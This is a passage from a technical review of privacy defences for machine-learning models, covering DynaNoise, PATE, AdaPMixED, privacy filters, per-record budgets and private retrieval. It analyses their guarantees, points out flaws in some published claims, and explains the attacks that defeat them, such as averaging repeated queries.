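Averaging can also hide the result of a single important attack. On CIFAR-10, SELENA defended better against LiRA than DynaNoise did (51.64% against 53.42%, where lower is better), and its score for that attack alone was higher even after accounting for its loss of accuracy. DynaNoise had the better overall score because four of the other five attacks did worse against it than against SELENA. Most of those attacks measure the model's confidence in slightly different ways, so the average counts much the same evidence several times.

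MIDPUT also gives one point of model accuracy the same weight as one point of attack success, which a hospital or a film-recommendation service might reasonably dispute. In HAMP's win on SST-2, 2.65 of its 7.1 points come from a rise in the model's accuracy, not from privacy.

Another adaptive defence worked much better against some attacks than others, which an average across attacks would have hidden. *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) added noise whose strength depended on how a fine-tuned model's response differed from its base model's. Protection improved consistently against LiRA and barely changed against the Zlib attack. At some noise levels, it got worse against Min-K and Min-K++, which use the least probable words in a text.

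Forough and Haddadi acknowledge that MIDPUT is not a worst-case guarantee, and write that readers should draw conclusions about security mainly from the results for each attack. But those results can only show leakage that the attacks can find. HAMP scored 50.00% against all six attacks on CIFAR-10, even though Aerni and colleagues had used canaries to expose substantial leakage from a HAMP model.

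### Entropy as a stand-in for sensitivity

The paper states that DynaNoise has no formal privacy guarantee, but it explains the design by analogy with differential privacy. It calls R(q) a practical analogue of local sensitivity and suggests that each query has an "effective privacy budget" ε(q) proportional to 1/σ(q). Confident answers get more noise, and so supposedly a smaller ε.

The evidence for the analogy concerns the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that shows how each output changes when each part of the input, such as a pixel, changes slightly. Forough and Haddadi argue that confident predictions tend to lie in regions where the output changes sharply, so low entropy should go with a large Jacobian.

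But differential privacy is about changes to the training data. For a fixed query q, local sensitivity asks how far the answer can move when someone changes one training record and trains the model again. The Jacobian keeps the trained model fixed and changes q. These quantities can be completely different:

- A programmer writes a rule by hand that labels a photograph "day" or "night" according to its brightness, with a steep change at the boundary. The Jacobian there is large. The sensitivity to training data is zero because there is no training data.
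- A model ignores its input and always returns the share of its training records that have diabetes. The Jacobian is zero, yet every record affects the answer.

For neural networks, the two might still be correlated, and retraining models without individual records would test this. The paper tests only the link between entropy and the Jacobian. The correlation was −0.41 on CIFAR-10 and −0.46 on ImageNet-10, so entropy accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the Jacobian on those datasets. On SST-2 it was +0.196, so the paper is wrong to describe the relationship as consistent across all three of its models.

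Setting the noise by entropy can also protect the wrong records. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, one of thousands in the training set, a model might give "cat" 99% whether or not it was trained on that photograph. An attacker can learn almost nothing from this answer, but DynaNoise adds noise of variance 0.390. For an odd picture that it has half memorised, the model might give the correct class 50% and a rival class 45%. Without that picture in training, it would give the correct class 5%. An attacker can learn a lot about membership from this answer, but DynaNoise adds noise of variance only 0.275 because the model looks unsure.

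In differential privacy, the standard deviation of the noise is usually set in proportion to the sensitivity, which keeps ε the same for every answer. DynaNoise's formula would not do this even if R(q) did measure local sensitivity. In the two worked answers, R(q) differs by a factor of 14, but the standard deviation differs by a factor of only 1.8. The claimed ε(q) also leaves out how much the answer can change, and the noise level alone does not determine ε.

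### What a privacy proof would need

If the owner set λ to zero, every answer would receive noise of the same scale, but DynaNoise would still not satisfy differential privacy, because nobody has bounded how far one training record can move the logits. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) proposes adding Gaussian noise of constant scale to the logits and losses of models that look for security flaws in software. The scale does not depend on the query, which avoids one kind of leak, but the owner tunes it by hand, which does not establish a value of ε.

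A designer can force a bound by clipping, which means shrinking any logit vector longer than a limit C to length C, so that any two vectors are at most 2C apart. To leave the confident answer above unchanged, C would have to be about 6.4, even after subtracting the mean from the logits. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5, the classical Gaussian formula then gives a standard deviation of about 125, which is so much larger than the top class's lead of 6.8 that the answer would be useless. DynaNoise's standard deviation of 0.62 would give the same guarantee for one answer only if no record could move the logit vector by more than 0.064.

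Ghitu and Wicker describe this loss of accuracy as typical. Protecting predictions with noise scaled to global sensitivity generally reduces accuracy more than training the whole model privately does.

Even with bounded logits, DynaNoise would have a second problem, because it computes its noise scale from the private model's answer. Suppose that including one record raises the top probability from 95% to 99%. The standard deviation of the noise then rises by 4.1%, seven times the 0.58% that smooth sensitivity permits for ten-dimensional Gaussian noise at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5. For bigger shifts in confidence, the scale can change by up to a factor of √(1 + λ), which is 2 at the demonstration's settings. Because that factor is finite, the change in scale need not rule out every (ε, δ) guarantee, as it does with the rule for the five debts. But someone would still have to prove a guarantee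 and include the privacy loss from the change in scale in the total.

Finally, DynaNoise has no privacy budget, so even a proven ε for each answer would not limit the total privacy loss. The paper's threat model instead assumes that attackers rarely repeat a query.

### Averaging over repeated queries

The algorithm draws fresh noise for each query, so an attacker who can repeat a query can average the noise away. Suppose they send the record behind the confident answer 100 times and undo the temperature. They subtract each reply's mean logit from its logits, to remove the unknown constant, and then average the replies. Each averaged logit is off by about 0.06, which lets the attacker calculate that the original top probability was between about 98.9% and 99.1%. Any attack that works on the undefended model then works again.

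The spread of the replies is informative too. After subtracting means, 100 answers over ten classes provide 99 × 9 = 891 independent pieces of evidence about the variance. The relative error of the estimate is √(2/891), or about 5%. The attacker would measure roughly 0.390 ± 0.018 for the confident answer and 0.120 ± 0.006 for the uncertain one. Anyone who knows σ₀² and λ can then rearrange DynaNoise's formula to recover the entropy:

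H(p) = log k · (1 − (σ(q)²/σ₀² − 1)/λ).

This gives 0.08 ± 0.14 for the confident answer and 2.15 ± 0.04 for the uncertain one. The defence is meant to hide the model's confidence, but the amount of noise reveals it. An attacker who doesn't know the settings can still rank records by how noisy their answers are.

An attacker who can already average the logits could get the same information from the variance, but less precisely. Hiding the average would therefore not be enough to repair DynaNoise, because the attacker could still use the variance. With constant noise, the variance would be the same for every query and would reveal nothing.

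Forough and Haddadi anticipate the averaging attack and cite earlier work on it by Rahimian and co-authors. They suggest limiting the number of queries per record, increasing the noise as queries accumulate, watching for suspicious patterns, and caching the first noisy answer so that it can be returned every time. They also list MemGuard as vulnerable to repeated queries, although it already gives them the same answer.

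Caching answers would stop an attacker from getting fresh noise by repeating the exact same query. But the attacker could still get fresh noise by changing one pixel, which hardly affects the logits. The owner could treat similar queries as the same one, as MemGuard does, but would then have to decide how similar they must be. The history of Diffix's sticky noise is a reason not to count on reusing noise as a full solution.

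The paper acknowledges that DynaNoise also does not protect against attacks that use only the predicted label. The reported accuracy suggests that DynaNoise changes few labels, so attacks like those that defeated MemGuard should still work.

### Other defences that adapt to each query

Unlike adaptive defences that give confident answers the most noise, *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives them the least. The method protects private documents that a language model looks up while writing a reply. It adds noise to the logits before the model chooses each token, a word or part of a word. When the model is confident and its most likely token has a large lead, the method adds very little noise. Otherwise, it adds more, increasing the amount with the entropy.

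Wang and colleagues reason that changing a document is unlikely to affect the output when the top token has a large lead, whereas Forough and Haddadi reason that a confident answer is a sign of memorisation. Each argument fits some cases, but neither defence measures the effect of removing a record. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the exception for confident tokens looks risky because a model that is copying a patient's message word for word may give the next word a very high probability.

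They compared their adaptive noise with constant noise, which gave nearly as much protection. On medical conversations, cases of verbatim copying by Pythia-6.9B fell from 264 to 135 with constant noise and to 127 with adaptive noise. For Llama2-7B, they fell from 235 to 172 with constant noise and to 168 with adaptive noise.

The first version of *Privacy-Aware Decoding* claimed an explicit (ε, δ) guarantee for each response, but its ε relied on an estimate of the sensitivity, taken from the top token's lead, rather than a proven bound. A later version bounds the sensitivity by clipping the logits, but acknowledges that the private logits still determine both the noise scale and which tokens are protected. The paper now describes ε as accounting for the noise actually added, and says it is "not a worst-case bound that holds uniformly over all inputs". Tokens outside the protected set have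 no guarantee. Wang and colleagues name a private version of the screening step as an important next task.

*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) had already described such a step. Its method adds noise to the model's combined prediction before checking whether that prediction needs protection, and counts the privacy loss from the check. A later section explains the full method.

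Entropy can have a useful sensitivity bound when it describes something simpler than a neural network's answer. *REAEDP* (2026) uses entropy to calibrate the noise in published histograms, and bases its claim of differential privacy on a bound on how much one record can change the entropy. For a histogram of 10,000 people, moving one person to another bar changes the entropy by at most about 0.001. The entropy of a classifier's answer has no comparable bound, since retraining without one record could in principle move it anywhere between 0 and log k.

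*Abstract Gradient Training* gives certified smooth-sensitivity bounds for small neural networks, which let the noise vary by query while keeping a differential privacy guarantee. Predictions far from the decision boundary get less noise, which is again the opposite of DynaNoise's rule.

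## PATE: fixed noise and a privacy cost computed from the data

DynaNoise has no privacy guarantee, partly because nobody has bounded how far one training record can move a neural network's logits. PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, gets a bound without analysing the network at all. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, describe a method with four steps:

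1. Split the private data into separate parts and train one model, called a teacher, on each part.
2. Show every teacher the same unlabelled public example and count the votes for each label.
3. Add random noise to every count and release only the label with the highest noisy count.
4. Train a new model, the student, on a fixed number of these labels, and publish the student instead of the teachers.

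Users can then query the student as often as they like with no further loss of privacy. The student was trained only on public examples and labels already released with differential privacy, so its answers count as post-processing.

### One record, one vote

Each record belongs to one part of the data, so it can affect only one teacher. Changing the record can therefore move at most one vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. This holds for any kind of model, because a teacher casts only one vote even if the change alters it completely.

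PATE is based on sample-and-aggregate, which Nissim and colleagues proposed in 2007. In PATE, the function run on each part of the data is the entire training process, and a vote combines the results.

The drawback is that each teacher trains on very little data. With 250 teachers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average teacher was right 83.9% of the time, but the noisy vote was right 93.2% of the time. A student that also learned from unlabelled images reached 98.0% accuracy.

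The original version of PATE used Laplace noise. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) switched to Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ. In Rényi differential privacy, each label then has a privacy loss of at most α/σ² at order α, whatever the data. These losses add up over labels, and the total converts to an (ε, δ) guarantee.

### A cost that depends on the votes

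PATE's noise scale doesn't depend on the private data, but the privacy loss it computes for each label does. If the winning label is so far ahead that noise almost never changes the result, moving one vote hardly affects what PATE releases, so the true privacy loss is far below α/σ².

To use this, the accounting starts from q, an upper bound on the probability that the noise changes the winner:

q = ½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ)/(2σ)).

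Here n* is the winning count, the sum runs over the other labels, and erfc is the complementary error function. Each term is the probability that one rival overtakes the winner. The 2018 paper then proves that the Rényi loss is at most

log((1 − q)·A^(α−1) + q·B^(α−1)) / (α − 1).

A limits how much more likely the winner can be under the real dataset than under a neighbouring one, and B does the same for the other labels on average. Both can be computed from q and σ. When q is small, A is very close to 1. B is larger, but it applies only to outcomes with a total probability of at most q. PATE takes the smaller of α/σ² and the bound built from A and B as the privacy loss.

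Two sets of votes from the MNIST experiment show the difference. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) lists them among its examples for an attack on PATE. The table applies the 2018 formulas to them with σ = 40 and, for single labels, α = 14.

| | Strong consensus | Split vote |
|---|---|---|
| Top two counts, out of 250 | 214 and 8 | 117 and 99 |
| q | 0.00094 | 0.56 |
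| Data-independent cost | 0.00875 | 0.00875 |
| Cost charged | 0.00046 | 0.00875 |
| ε for 1,000 such labels, at δ = 10^-5 | 1.3 | 6.0 |

For the strong consensus, A is 1.00013 and B is 1.14, and the privacy cost is 19 times smaller than the data-independent one. For the split vote, q is too large for the theorem to apply, so PATE uses the data-independent cost.

In the 2016 experiments, the data-independent ε was about 5.80 for 100 labels on MNIST and 26 for 1,000 labels on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The data-dependent analysis reduced these to 2.04 and 8.19.

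The 2018 paper overstates how much Gaussian noise helps. It gives q as about e^-4 (0.018) with Laplace noise and about e^-16 (10^-7) with Gaussian noise when the winner leads by 4σ. But its own formula for q gives 0.0023 for Gaussian noise against a single rival, which is still a clear improvement over Laplace noise. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) compared a family of noise shapes and found Gaussian noise close to the best for returning the true winner.

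### Refusing to answer split votes

A few split votes can use up most of the privacy budget, and their labels are also the most likely to be wrong. It makes sense to refuse to answer these queries, but a simple rule such as "answer only if the top count is at least 200" would leak information about individual records. If the top count were exactly 200, removing one person's record could lower it to 199 and change an answer to a refusal.

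The 2018 version therefore adds noise to the test too. For MNIST, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 150 to the top count and refuses to answer if the result is below 200. Otherwise, it holds the usual vote with fresh noise. One record changes the top count by at most 1, so each test has a privacy cost of α/(2 · 150²) at order α, or 0.00031 at order 14, whether or not PATE answers.

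With this much noise, the test filters queries only roughly. The strong consensus in the table would pass 54% of the time and the split vote 29%. Even so, the split vote's expected privacy cost falls from 0.00875 to 0.0028, while the consensus query's rises slightly, from 0.00046 to 0.00056.

Papernot and colleagues also tested PATE on Glyph, a set of 65 million images of 150 printed symbols, with 5,000 teachers. It answered 10,762 queries at ε = 2.03 and δ = 10^-8. A standard data-independent calculation gives ε = 8.42 for the same queries. The student was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a model trained without privacy.

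A two-round version reduced ε to 0.837. In the second round, PATE compares the votes with the partly trained student's predictions and uses privacy budget on a new label only if a noisy test finds that they disagree. The student's predictions are already safe to use, so only the votes need protection. In these experiments, the noisy tests used a third to a half of the privacy budget.

### Publishing the cost

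PATE computes the privacy cost from the teachers' votes, so the total ε is itself private information. If one teacher in the consensus example switches from the winner to the runner-up, the privacy cost of that label rises from 0.000463 to 0.000496. An attacker who knew every record except one could compute both figures and use an exact published cost to tell which dataset was real.

The 2016 paper acknowledged that ε "should not be revealed", but reported it without noise. The 2018 paper shows how to publish it safely by adding noise scaled to its smooth sensitivity. Noise scaled to global sensitivity would be too large, because one record can change its teacher's vote on every query. Smooth sensitivity is much smaller, because most votes are so one-sided that many teachers would have to switch before ε changed much.

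For MNIST, the student submitted 640 examples and PATE answered 283 of them on average. The calculation at order 14 has three parts:

- 1.18 for the tests and votes
- 0.52 for publishing the cost
- 0.82 for converting to ε at δ = 10^-5.

These add up to 2.52. The published figure also includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.385, which is 6.23 times the smooth sensitivity of 0.0618. The table compares the raw and sanitised values. The raw values are averages over random choices of queries, so some differ slightly from those quoted above.

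| Task | Raw ε | Sanitised ε | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.52 | 0.385 |
| SVHN | 4.96 | 5.45 | 0.350 |
| Adult (US census) | 1.68 | 2.09 | 0.263 |
| Glyph | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.152 |
| Glyph, two rounds | 0.837 | 1.00 | 0.081 |

Sanitising adds between 10% and 26% to ε. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Papernot and colleagues chose some of the settings after looking at the private data. The MNIST row also has a small error in the conversion, which divides ln(10^5) by 14, although the paper's theorem divides by α − 1, which is 13. Correcting this gives ε values of 2.07 and 2.59.

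A sanitised ε is safe to publish, but it is not a differential privacy guarantee of that size. Redberg, Zhu and Wang (2023) point out in *Generalized PTR* that the definition of differential privacy covers every possible dataset, including ones on which the teachers constantly disagree. If all 640 MNIST queries had passed the test with split votes, ε would have been about 4.8, which is the formal guarantee for the tests and votes. It limits a membership attacker's success rate to 99.2%, whereas an ε of 2.00 would limit it to 88%.

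Redberg and colleagues close this gap by extending propose-test-release, Dwork and Lei's method of checking the data privately before answering. The data holder fixes a budget ε in advance and trains the student. The data holder then computes a noisy upper bound on the data-dependent cost and releases the student only if this bound is below the budget. The total privacy cost is the budget plus the cost of the test, with a δ that includes the chance that the test passes wrongly. This guarantee holds for every dataset, because the data holder almost always releases nothing when a dataset has too many split votes.

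### A constant that hides the noise

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Deep Learning with Smooth Sensitivity*, tried to label data with almost no privacy loss by changing the vote counts. They add a constant c, such as 10^100, to the winning count before adding noise, so noise of scale 10^10 has no realistic chance of changing the winner. The paper reports an ε of approximately 0 for 9,000 MNIST labels.

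When the vote is close, one record could change which label receives the constant, so the method multiplies the noise scale by roughly c. It treats a lead of more than three votes as safe and uses the smaller noise in that case. The noise scale therefore depends on the private votes and changes abruptly.

To test this switch, suppose 250 teachers split 127 to 123 between two of ten labels. The lead is 4, so the method almost certainly returns the true winner. If one teacher changes its vote, the split becomes 126 to 124 and the lead falls to 2. The noise scale rises to about 10^110, which is far larger than the constant, so the method is about equally likely to return any of the ten labels.

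The nine labels other than the original winner have a total probability of practically 0 for the first dataset and about 0.9 for the second. Differential privacy would need a δ of about 0.9 at any usable ε, so the claim that ε is near 0 is wrong.

The paper defines smooth sensitivity incorrectly, covering only datasets one change away instead of every possible dataset. Under the correct definition, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5, even a unanimous vote of 250 would have a smooth sensitivity of about 0.08c. The noise scale would be at least 0.3c, so increasing c would only increase the noise. Without the constant, Laplace noise of scale 4 would give the same ε and would be very unlikely to overturn a lead of 250 votes.

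The reported accuracy fits this analysis. On MNIST, 94.33% of the method's labels were correct, compared with 94.37% for a vote with no noise. For most queries, the method released the winner of the vote without protecting it.

Propose-test-release is a sound way to release an exact winner. It tests how many teachers would have to switch their votes before one more switch could change the result. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5, the threshold is again about 23. The consensus vote above is about 100 switches from a tie and would pass, while the split vote is nine away and would almost always fail. Every test still uses some of the privacy budget.

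### Recovering the votes by repeating a query

PATE draws fresh noise for every query. If an attacker can query the teachers' vote directly, they can send the same example many times and record how often each label wins. Wang, Schuster and colleagues showed that the attacker can then recover the vote counts by searching for the counts that best explain these frequencies, given the publicly known noise scale.

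The attack stayed within the privacy budgets of the 2018 experiments. On average, it miscounted 11% of the votes on MNIST and 5% on SVHN. A tighter budget would not reliably prevent it, because some of the queries that reveal the most about the votes are also among those that use the least budget in PATE's accounting.

Adding more noise usually helped the attacker. With no noise, the same label wins every time, so the attacker learns nothing about the other counts. For the consensus vote of 214, another label wins less than 0.1% of the time at σ = 40, but about 30% of the time at σ = 100. Those wins show how the remaining votes are divided.

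None of this breaks differential privacy, since one training record still changes the counts by at most one vote. The person at risk is the one described in the query. Wang and colleagues showed this by training 250 models to predict income from census data with all information about education removed. They guessed that a person had a PhD if fewer than 75% of the models agreed on the prediction. In a test set where half the people had PhDs, 75% of those flagged this way had one. The training data contained few PhD holders, so the models disagreed more about them.

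Caching answers has the same weakness here as with DynaNoise. Publishing only the student avoids the problem, because users then cannot make the teachers vote again.

### Voting on text

PATE is harder to apply to language models because a question can have many good answers. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) adapts the method to tasks such as writing synthetic patient records. Each teacher can be the same language model with a different part of the private data in its prompt, so adding teachers requires no training. The teachers vote on one token at a time.

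Suppose 1,000 teacher models each give roughly equal probability to the same 100 first names for a made-up patient. If they sample independently, each name gets about ten votes, and noise large enough to protect privacy hides which name got the most. Lowering the models' temperature would make them agree more often, but the records would repeat a few common names.

Hot PATE makes the teachers' random choices agree without changing any teacher's probabilities. For each token j, the system draws one random number uⱼ from an exponential distribution and shares it with every teacher. Each teacher votes for the token with the largest value of pⱼ/uⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability it gives token j. Any single teacher still chooses each name 1% of the time, but all 1,000 choose the same name on each draw, and that name will probably be different on the next draw.

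Two teachers choose the same token less often when their probabilities differ. If the total variation distance between their distributions is d, they agree with probability (1 − d)/(1 + d), which is 67% for d = 0.2.

The privacy argument is the same as for the original PATE. The shared random numbers do not depend on the data, and each teacher votes without seeing the others' probabilities, so one record still changes at most one vote. The noisy vote and the data-dependent accounting still apply, and the larger majorities reduce the privacy loss per token. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the privacy loss at a given quality was orders of magnitude lower than with independent votes.

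Coordination helps only with information that many teachers share. If the prompt asks for a patient's ID number, every teacher has a different answer, no token gets enough votes, and the system returns a failure.

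## Private answers from language models: budgets kept for each record

PATE's privacy loss stops growing once the student is trained. In a system that uses private text for every reply, the loss keeps growing, so the owner must track it for as long as people use the system. The loss is also uneven, since most replies barely depend on any one record and a few depend heavily on one or two.

### Mixing private and public predictions

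AdaPMixED, the method in *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, splits the private text into parts, as PATE does, and fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2 on each. The original GPT-2 serves as a public model that never saw the private text. For each token, the system takes four steps:

1. Mix a tiny share of the private models' average prediction into the public prediction, add Gaussian noise, and measure how far the result is from the public prediction. If it is too far, sample the token from the public model alone and stop.
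2. Otherwise, mix each private model's prediction with the public one, using as much of the private prediction as a fixed limit on the distance allows.
3. Average these mixtures and sample the token from the average.
4. Recompute the average without each private model in turn, and add the largest change to the running privacy loss.

The distances and changes are Rényi divergences. Step 3 adds no noise, because sampling is already random. If removing one model hardly changes the probabilities, the sampled token reveals little about that model's data.

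On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the system made 99,840 predictions with a computed ε of 5.248 at δ = 10^-5. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 29.99, compared with 32.53 for a model trained by DP-SGD at ε = 8.

The screening in step 1 contributed little to this. At the published settings, the private models can change each probability in the test by at most 0.0001, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The test's result therefore depends almost entirely on the noise and the public model. In a run of 9,728 predictions, screening sent 10.5% of them to the public model but reduced the Rényi loss by only about 7%, so it did not pick out the predictions with the highest loss.

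Most of the saving comes from step 4, which measures the loss on the actual data. As with PATE, the resulting ε is private information and is not a guarantee for every dataset. The paper also proves a bound that holds for every dataset, but at these settings that bound allows a Rényi loss of about 14 per token, or 1.4 million for the whole run.

According to the paper, the owner also cannot simply stop when the computed ε reaches a chosen limit, because the stopping time would then depend on the private data and leak information about it.

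### Privacy filters

A privacy filter is a stopping rule that does not have this problem. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, introduced the idea. The data holder fixes a total budget ε_total, and before each answer checks whether

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_t ≤ ε_total,

where ε_t is the privacy loss of the answer about to be released. If the sum is too large, the data holder stops or chooses a noisier answer. Any δs have a budget of their own.

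The usual composition theorems assume that every ε is fixed in advance. A filter lets an analyst choose each ε after seeing the earlier answers. For pure differential privacy, the proof is short. For any two neighbouring datasets and any sequence of answers, each new answer, given the earlier ones, is at most e^(ε_t) times as likely under one dataset as under the other. The product of these factors is at most e^(ε_total), because the filter stops before the sum of the ε_t can exceed the budget, ε_total. *DDUO* (2021), which presents a tool that tracks privacy loss while a program runs, notes that under basic composition, choosing each ε this way gives the same privacy bound as fixing them all in advance.

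For many small losses, a tighter rule is available. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, prove that the data holder can continue as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε²) + ½Σε² ≤ ε_total,

where the sums include the next answer. With a budget of 1 and δ = 10^-5, this allows 416 answers at ε = 0.01 each, while basic composition allows 100. Earlier filters of this kind had worse constants than the theorems for losses fixed in advance, and this one matches them.

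Either rule works only if the data holder can calculate ε_t from public information and earlier answers. AdaPMixED calculates its privacy losses from the private models, so it cannot use them in a filter like this.

### A separate budget for each record

An ordinary filter charges everyone for every answer, including people whom the answer does not concern. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, charge each record separately. The charge to record X for query t is

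ρ_t(X) = the maximum of D(A_t(S), A_t(S without X)) over all datasets S that contain X,

where A_t is the algorithm that answers the query and D is the Rényi divergence, taken in whichever direction is larger. The maximum covers every possible set of other records, so the charge depends only on X itself, the query and the answers already released. For a noisy count, it is zero if the person does not belong to the group being counted.

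Each record has the same budget B. The data holder uses record X in query t only if X's earlier charges plus ρ_t(X) come to at most B. Otherwise, the data holder drops X from that query and charges it nothing.

Suppose a hospital's database includes two patients, Ann and Ben, and each has a budget of 1. The hospital answers three counting queries with Laplace noise of scale 2, which costs 0.5 for each patient counted. (Pure differential privacy is the limit of the Rényi version as the order goes to infinity, so the same rule applies.)

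| Query | Ann matches? | Ann's total afterwards | Ben matches? | Ben's total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many have diabetes? | yes | 0.5 | no | 0 |
| How many have high blood pressure? | yes | 1.0 | yes | 0.5 |
| How many have asthma? | yes, but dropped | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 |

Using Ann in the third query would bring her total to 1.5, so the hospital leaves her out and adds noise to a count that is one too low. The three answers together satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1. An ordinary filter with the same budget would have blocked the third query entirely.

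The method can answer any number of queries if each person's data affects only a few of them. Feldman and Zrnic give the example of a platform that counts how many users take part in each of a long series of activities.

### Why dropping a record is safe

Dropping Ann is a decision based on private data, but it does not leak information the way a noise level computed from private data can, because it depends only on her own record and on answers that are already public. If those answers are held fixed, everyone else's charges are the same whether or not Ann is in the database, so the hospital uses the same other records either way. Once it drops Ann, the records in use are identical in both cases, and the next answer reveals nothing more about her.

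This argument fails if the charges depend on the rest of the actual dataset. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) defines a loss of that kind, which compares the real dataset with and without one person. This loss is often smaller, but it lets Ann's presence change Ben's charge, and therefore whether the hospital drops him. Her record would then still influence the answers through Ben after the hospital had dropped her. Feldman and Zrnic therefore rule out this definition for their filter. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* recommends the measure as a tool for analysis and advises against using it to set noise.

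### Why the totals must stay secret

Ann's running total depends on her medical record. It rises from 0 to 0.5 after the diabetes query only if she has diabetes. If the hospital displayed the total, anyone who saw it rise would know she has diabetes, despite the noise in the count.

Publishing only the number of exhausted records would not solve this. An attacker who knew everyone's record except Ann's could work out how many of the others had run out, then subtract that from the published number to learn whether Ann's had run out. So the hospital can't tell users how many people the asthma count leaves out unless it adds noise to that number too and deducts the privacy loss from the budget.

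The hospital can safely show Ann her own total, since other patients affect it only through answers that are already public. Showing her a per-instance loss could expose someone else. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, developed ways to publish such losses privately for one method of training models, using little or no extra privacy budget.

What the hospital can always publish is the budget B. It holds for every dataset, unlike the ε that AdaPMixED computes after the fact.

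### Retrieval with a budget for each document

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a natural use for individual budgets. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for the ones most relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. An attacker can test whether a particular document is in the collection by asking questions that the document would help to answer.

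Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, apply Feldman and Zrnic's filter to this setting. Their first method, MURAG, gives each document a budget of M · ε_q, enough for M queries at ε_q each. For each query, it takes three steps:

1. Set aside every document with less than ε_q left.
2. Find all the remaining documents whose relevance score is above a fixed threshold, and charge each of them ε_q.
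3. Pass the most relevant of these to a private method for answering a single question.

The answering method, adapted from work by Koga and co-authors, divides the documents into groups and runs the language model once on each group. Each group's run votes for the next token. The system also runs the model without any documents. If a noisy test finds enough votes for the token from that run, the system uses it and uses no more of ε_q. Otherwise, it picks a token at random, favouring those with more votes, which uses up part of ε_q. The answer ends early if ε_q runs out.

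The full sequence of answers satisfies differential privacy with ε = M · ε_q and δ = 0, however many questions people ask. The guarantee limits what the answers reveal about whether any one document is present.

A fixed threshold can be too low for some questions, and hundreds of documents may then use up privacy budget even though the model can read only 50. The second method, MURAG-ADA, uses part of ε_q to choose a threshold for each question. It sorts documents into bins by relevance and, starting with the most relevant bin, adds up noisy counts until the total reaches the number it needs. Only documents in the bins it has counted use any of their budget.

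Wu and colleagues measured the share of retrieved documents that were truly among the 50 most relevant. In these tests, each document could be used for only one query.

| Questions | MURAG | MURAG-ADA |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (unrelated questions) | 78.8% | 92.6% |
| Trivia Questions (unrelated questions) | 72.2% | 94.6% |
| MQuAKE (groups of related questions) | 17.6% | 40.7% |

With a total ε of 10 for 100 questions, both methods usually gave more correct answers than the same language model without documents. Applying the single-question method repeatedly and adding up the privacy losses required a total ε of about 1,000 to do as well. MURAG did slightly better than MURAG-ADA on unrelated questions, despite its less precise retrieval, because it used no privacy budget to choose thresholds. MURAG-ADA was clearly better on related questions.

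### Charging only the nearest records

MURAG deducts from the privacy budget of every document above the threshold, including those it then leaves out, which keeps each document's deduction independent of the other documents. Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, use a simpler rule. Their system puts the private examples most similar to a question into the model's prompts, deducts only from the budgets of those examples, and in the classification tests uses each one once.

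Whether an example is among the nearest depends on which others are in the database, so this rule has the flaw that Feldman and Zrnic warned about. Suppose each query uses only the nearest record and then retires it, and an attacker keeps repeating one query. With Ann in the database, the first three answers use Ann, Ben and Carl in turn. Without her, they use Ben, Carl and Dana. The system uses Ann's record only once, but her presence changes all three answers and can change later ones too.

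Each answer still has its own privacy guarantee, but the losses add up over all the queries. At ε = 0.5, the classification system already adds noise with a standard deviation of about 10 to a vote among ten model runs. Covering all 200 test questions by ordinary composition would take about 14 times as much noise. The paper reports large gains in accuracy over random selection of examples, but its privacy accounting does not support the ε values it gives for them. Using a fixed similarity threshold, and deducting from the privacy budget of every example above it, would avoid the problem.

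### What the guarantee covers

*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey by one of MURAG's designers, explains why the ε values for private retrieval are hard to compare. An ε of 10 may apply to one answer, to one document over all answers, or to a synthetic copy of the whole collection.

The privacy guarantee for each document also may not apply to a person. If a patient has 20 documents in the collection, the general bound for that patient is 20 times larger, so ε = 10 becomes ε = 200. A smaller bound may hold for a particular system, but someone would have to prove it. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, each document is a conversation between a patient and a doctor, and nothing in the data shows how many belong to the same patient.

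Many retrieval systems show users the sources for an answer, which these guarantees do not allow. A system can display a document only if it is in the collection, so the probability of displaying each one can be at most δ, however large ε is. This holds even if the system chooses at random which real documents to show.

Wu and colleagues also tested MURAG against a membership attack that asks 30 questions about each document. The area under the attack's ROC curve fell from about 0.6 to about 0.5. As Zhang points out, a guarantee with ε = 10 is far too weak to explain this result. The budgets are a simpler explanation, because if each document can serve only one query, at most one of the attacker's 30 answers can draw on the target document.

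### Worse answers for popular documents

The same limit hurts honest users. If someone asks a question twice, the second answer cannot use the documents behind the first. Zhang models this by supposing that each query independently charges a given document with probability p. If the document can serve only one query, the chance that it is still available for query t is

(1 − p)^(t − 1).

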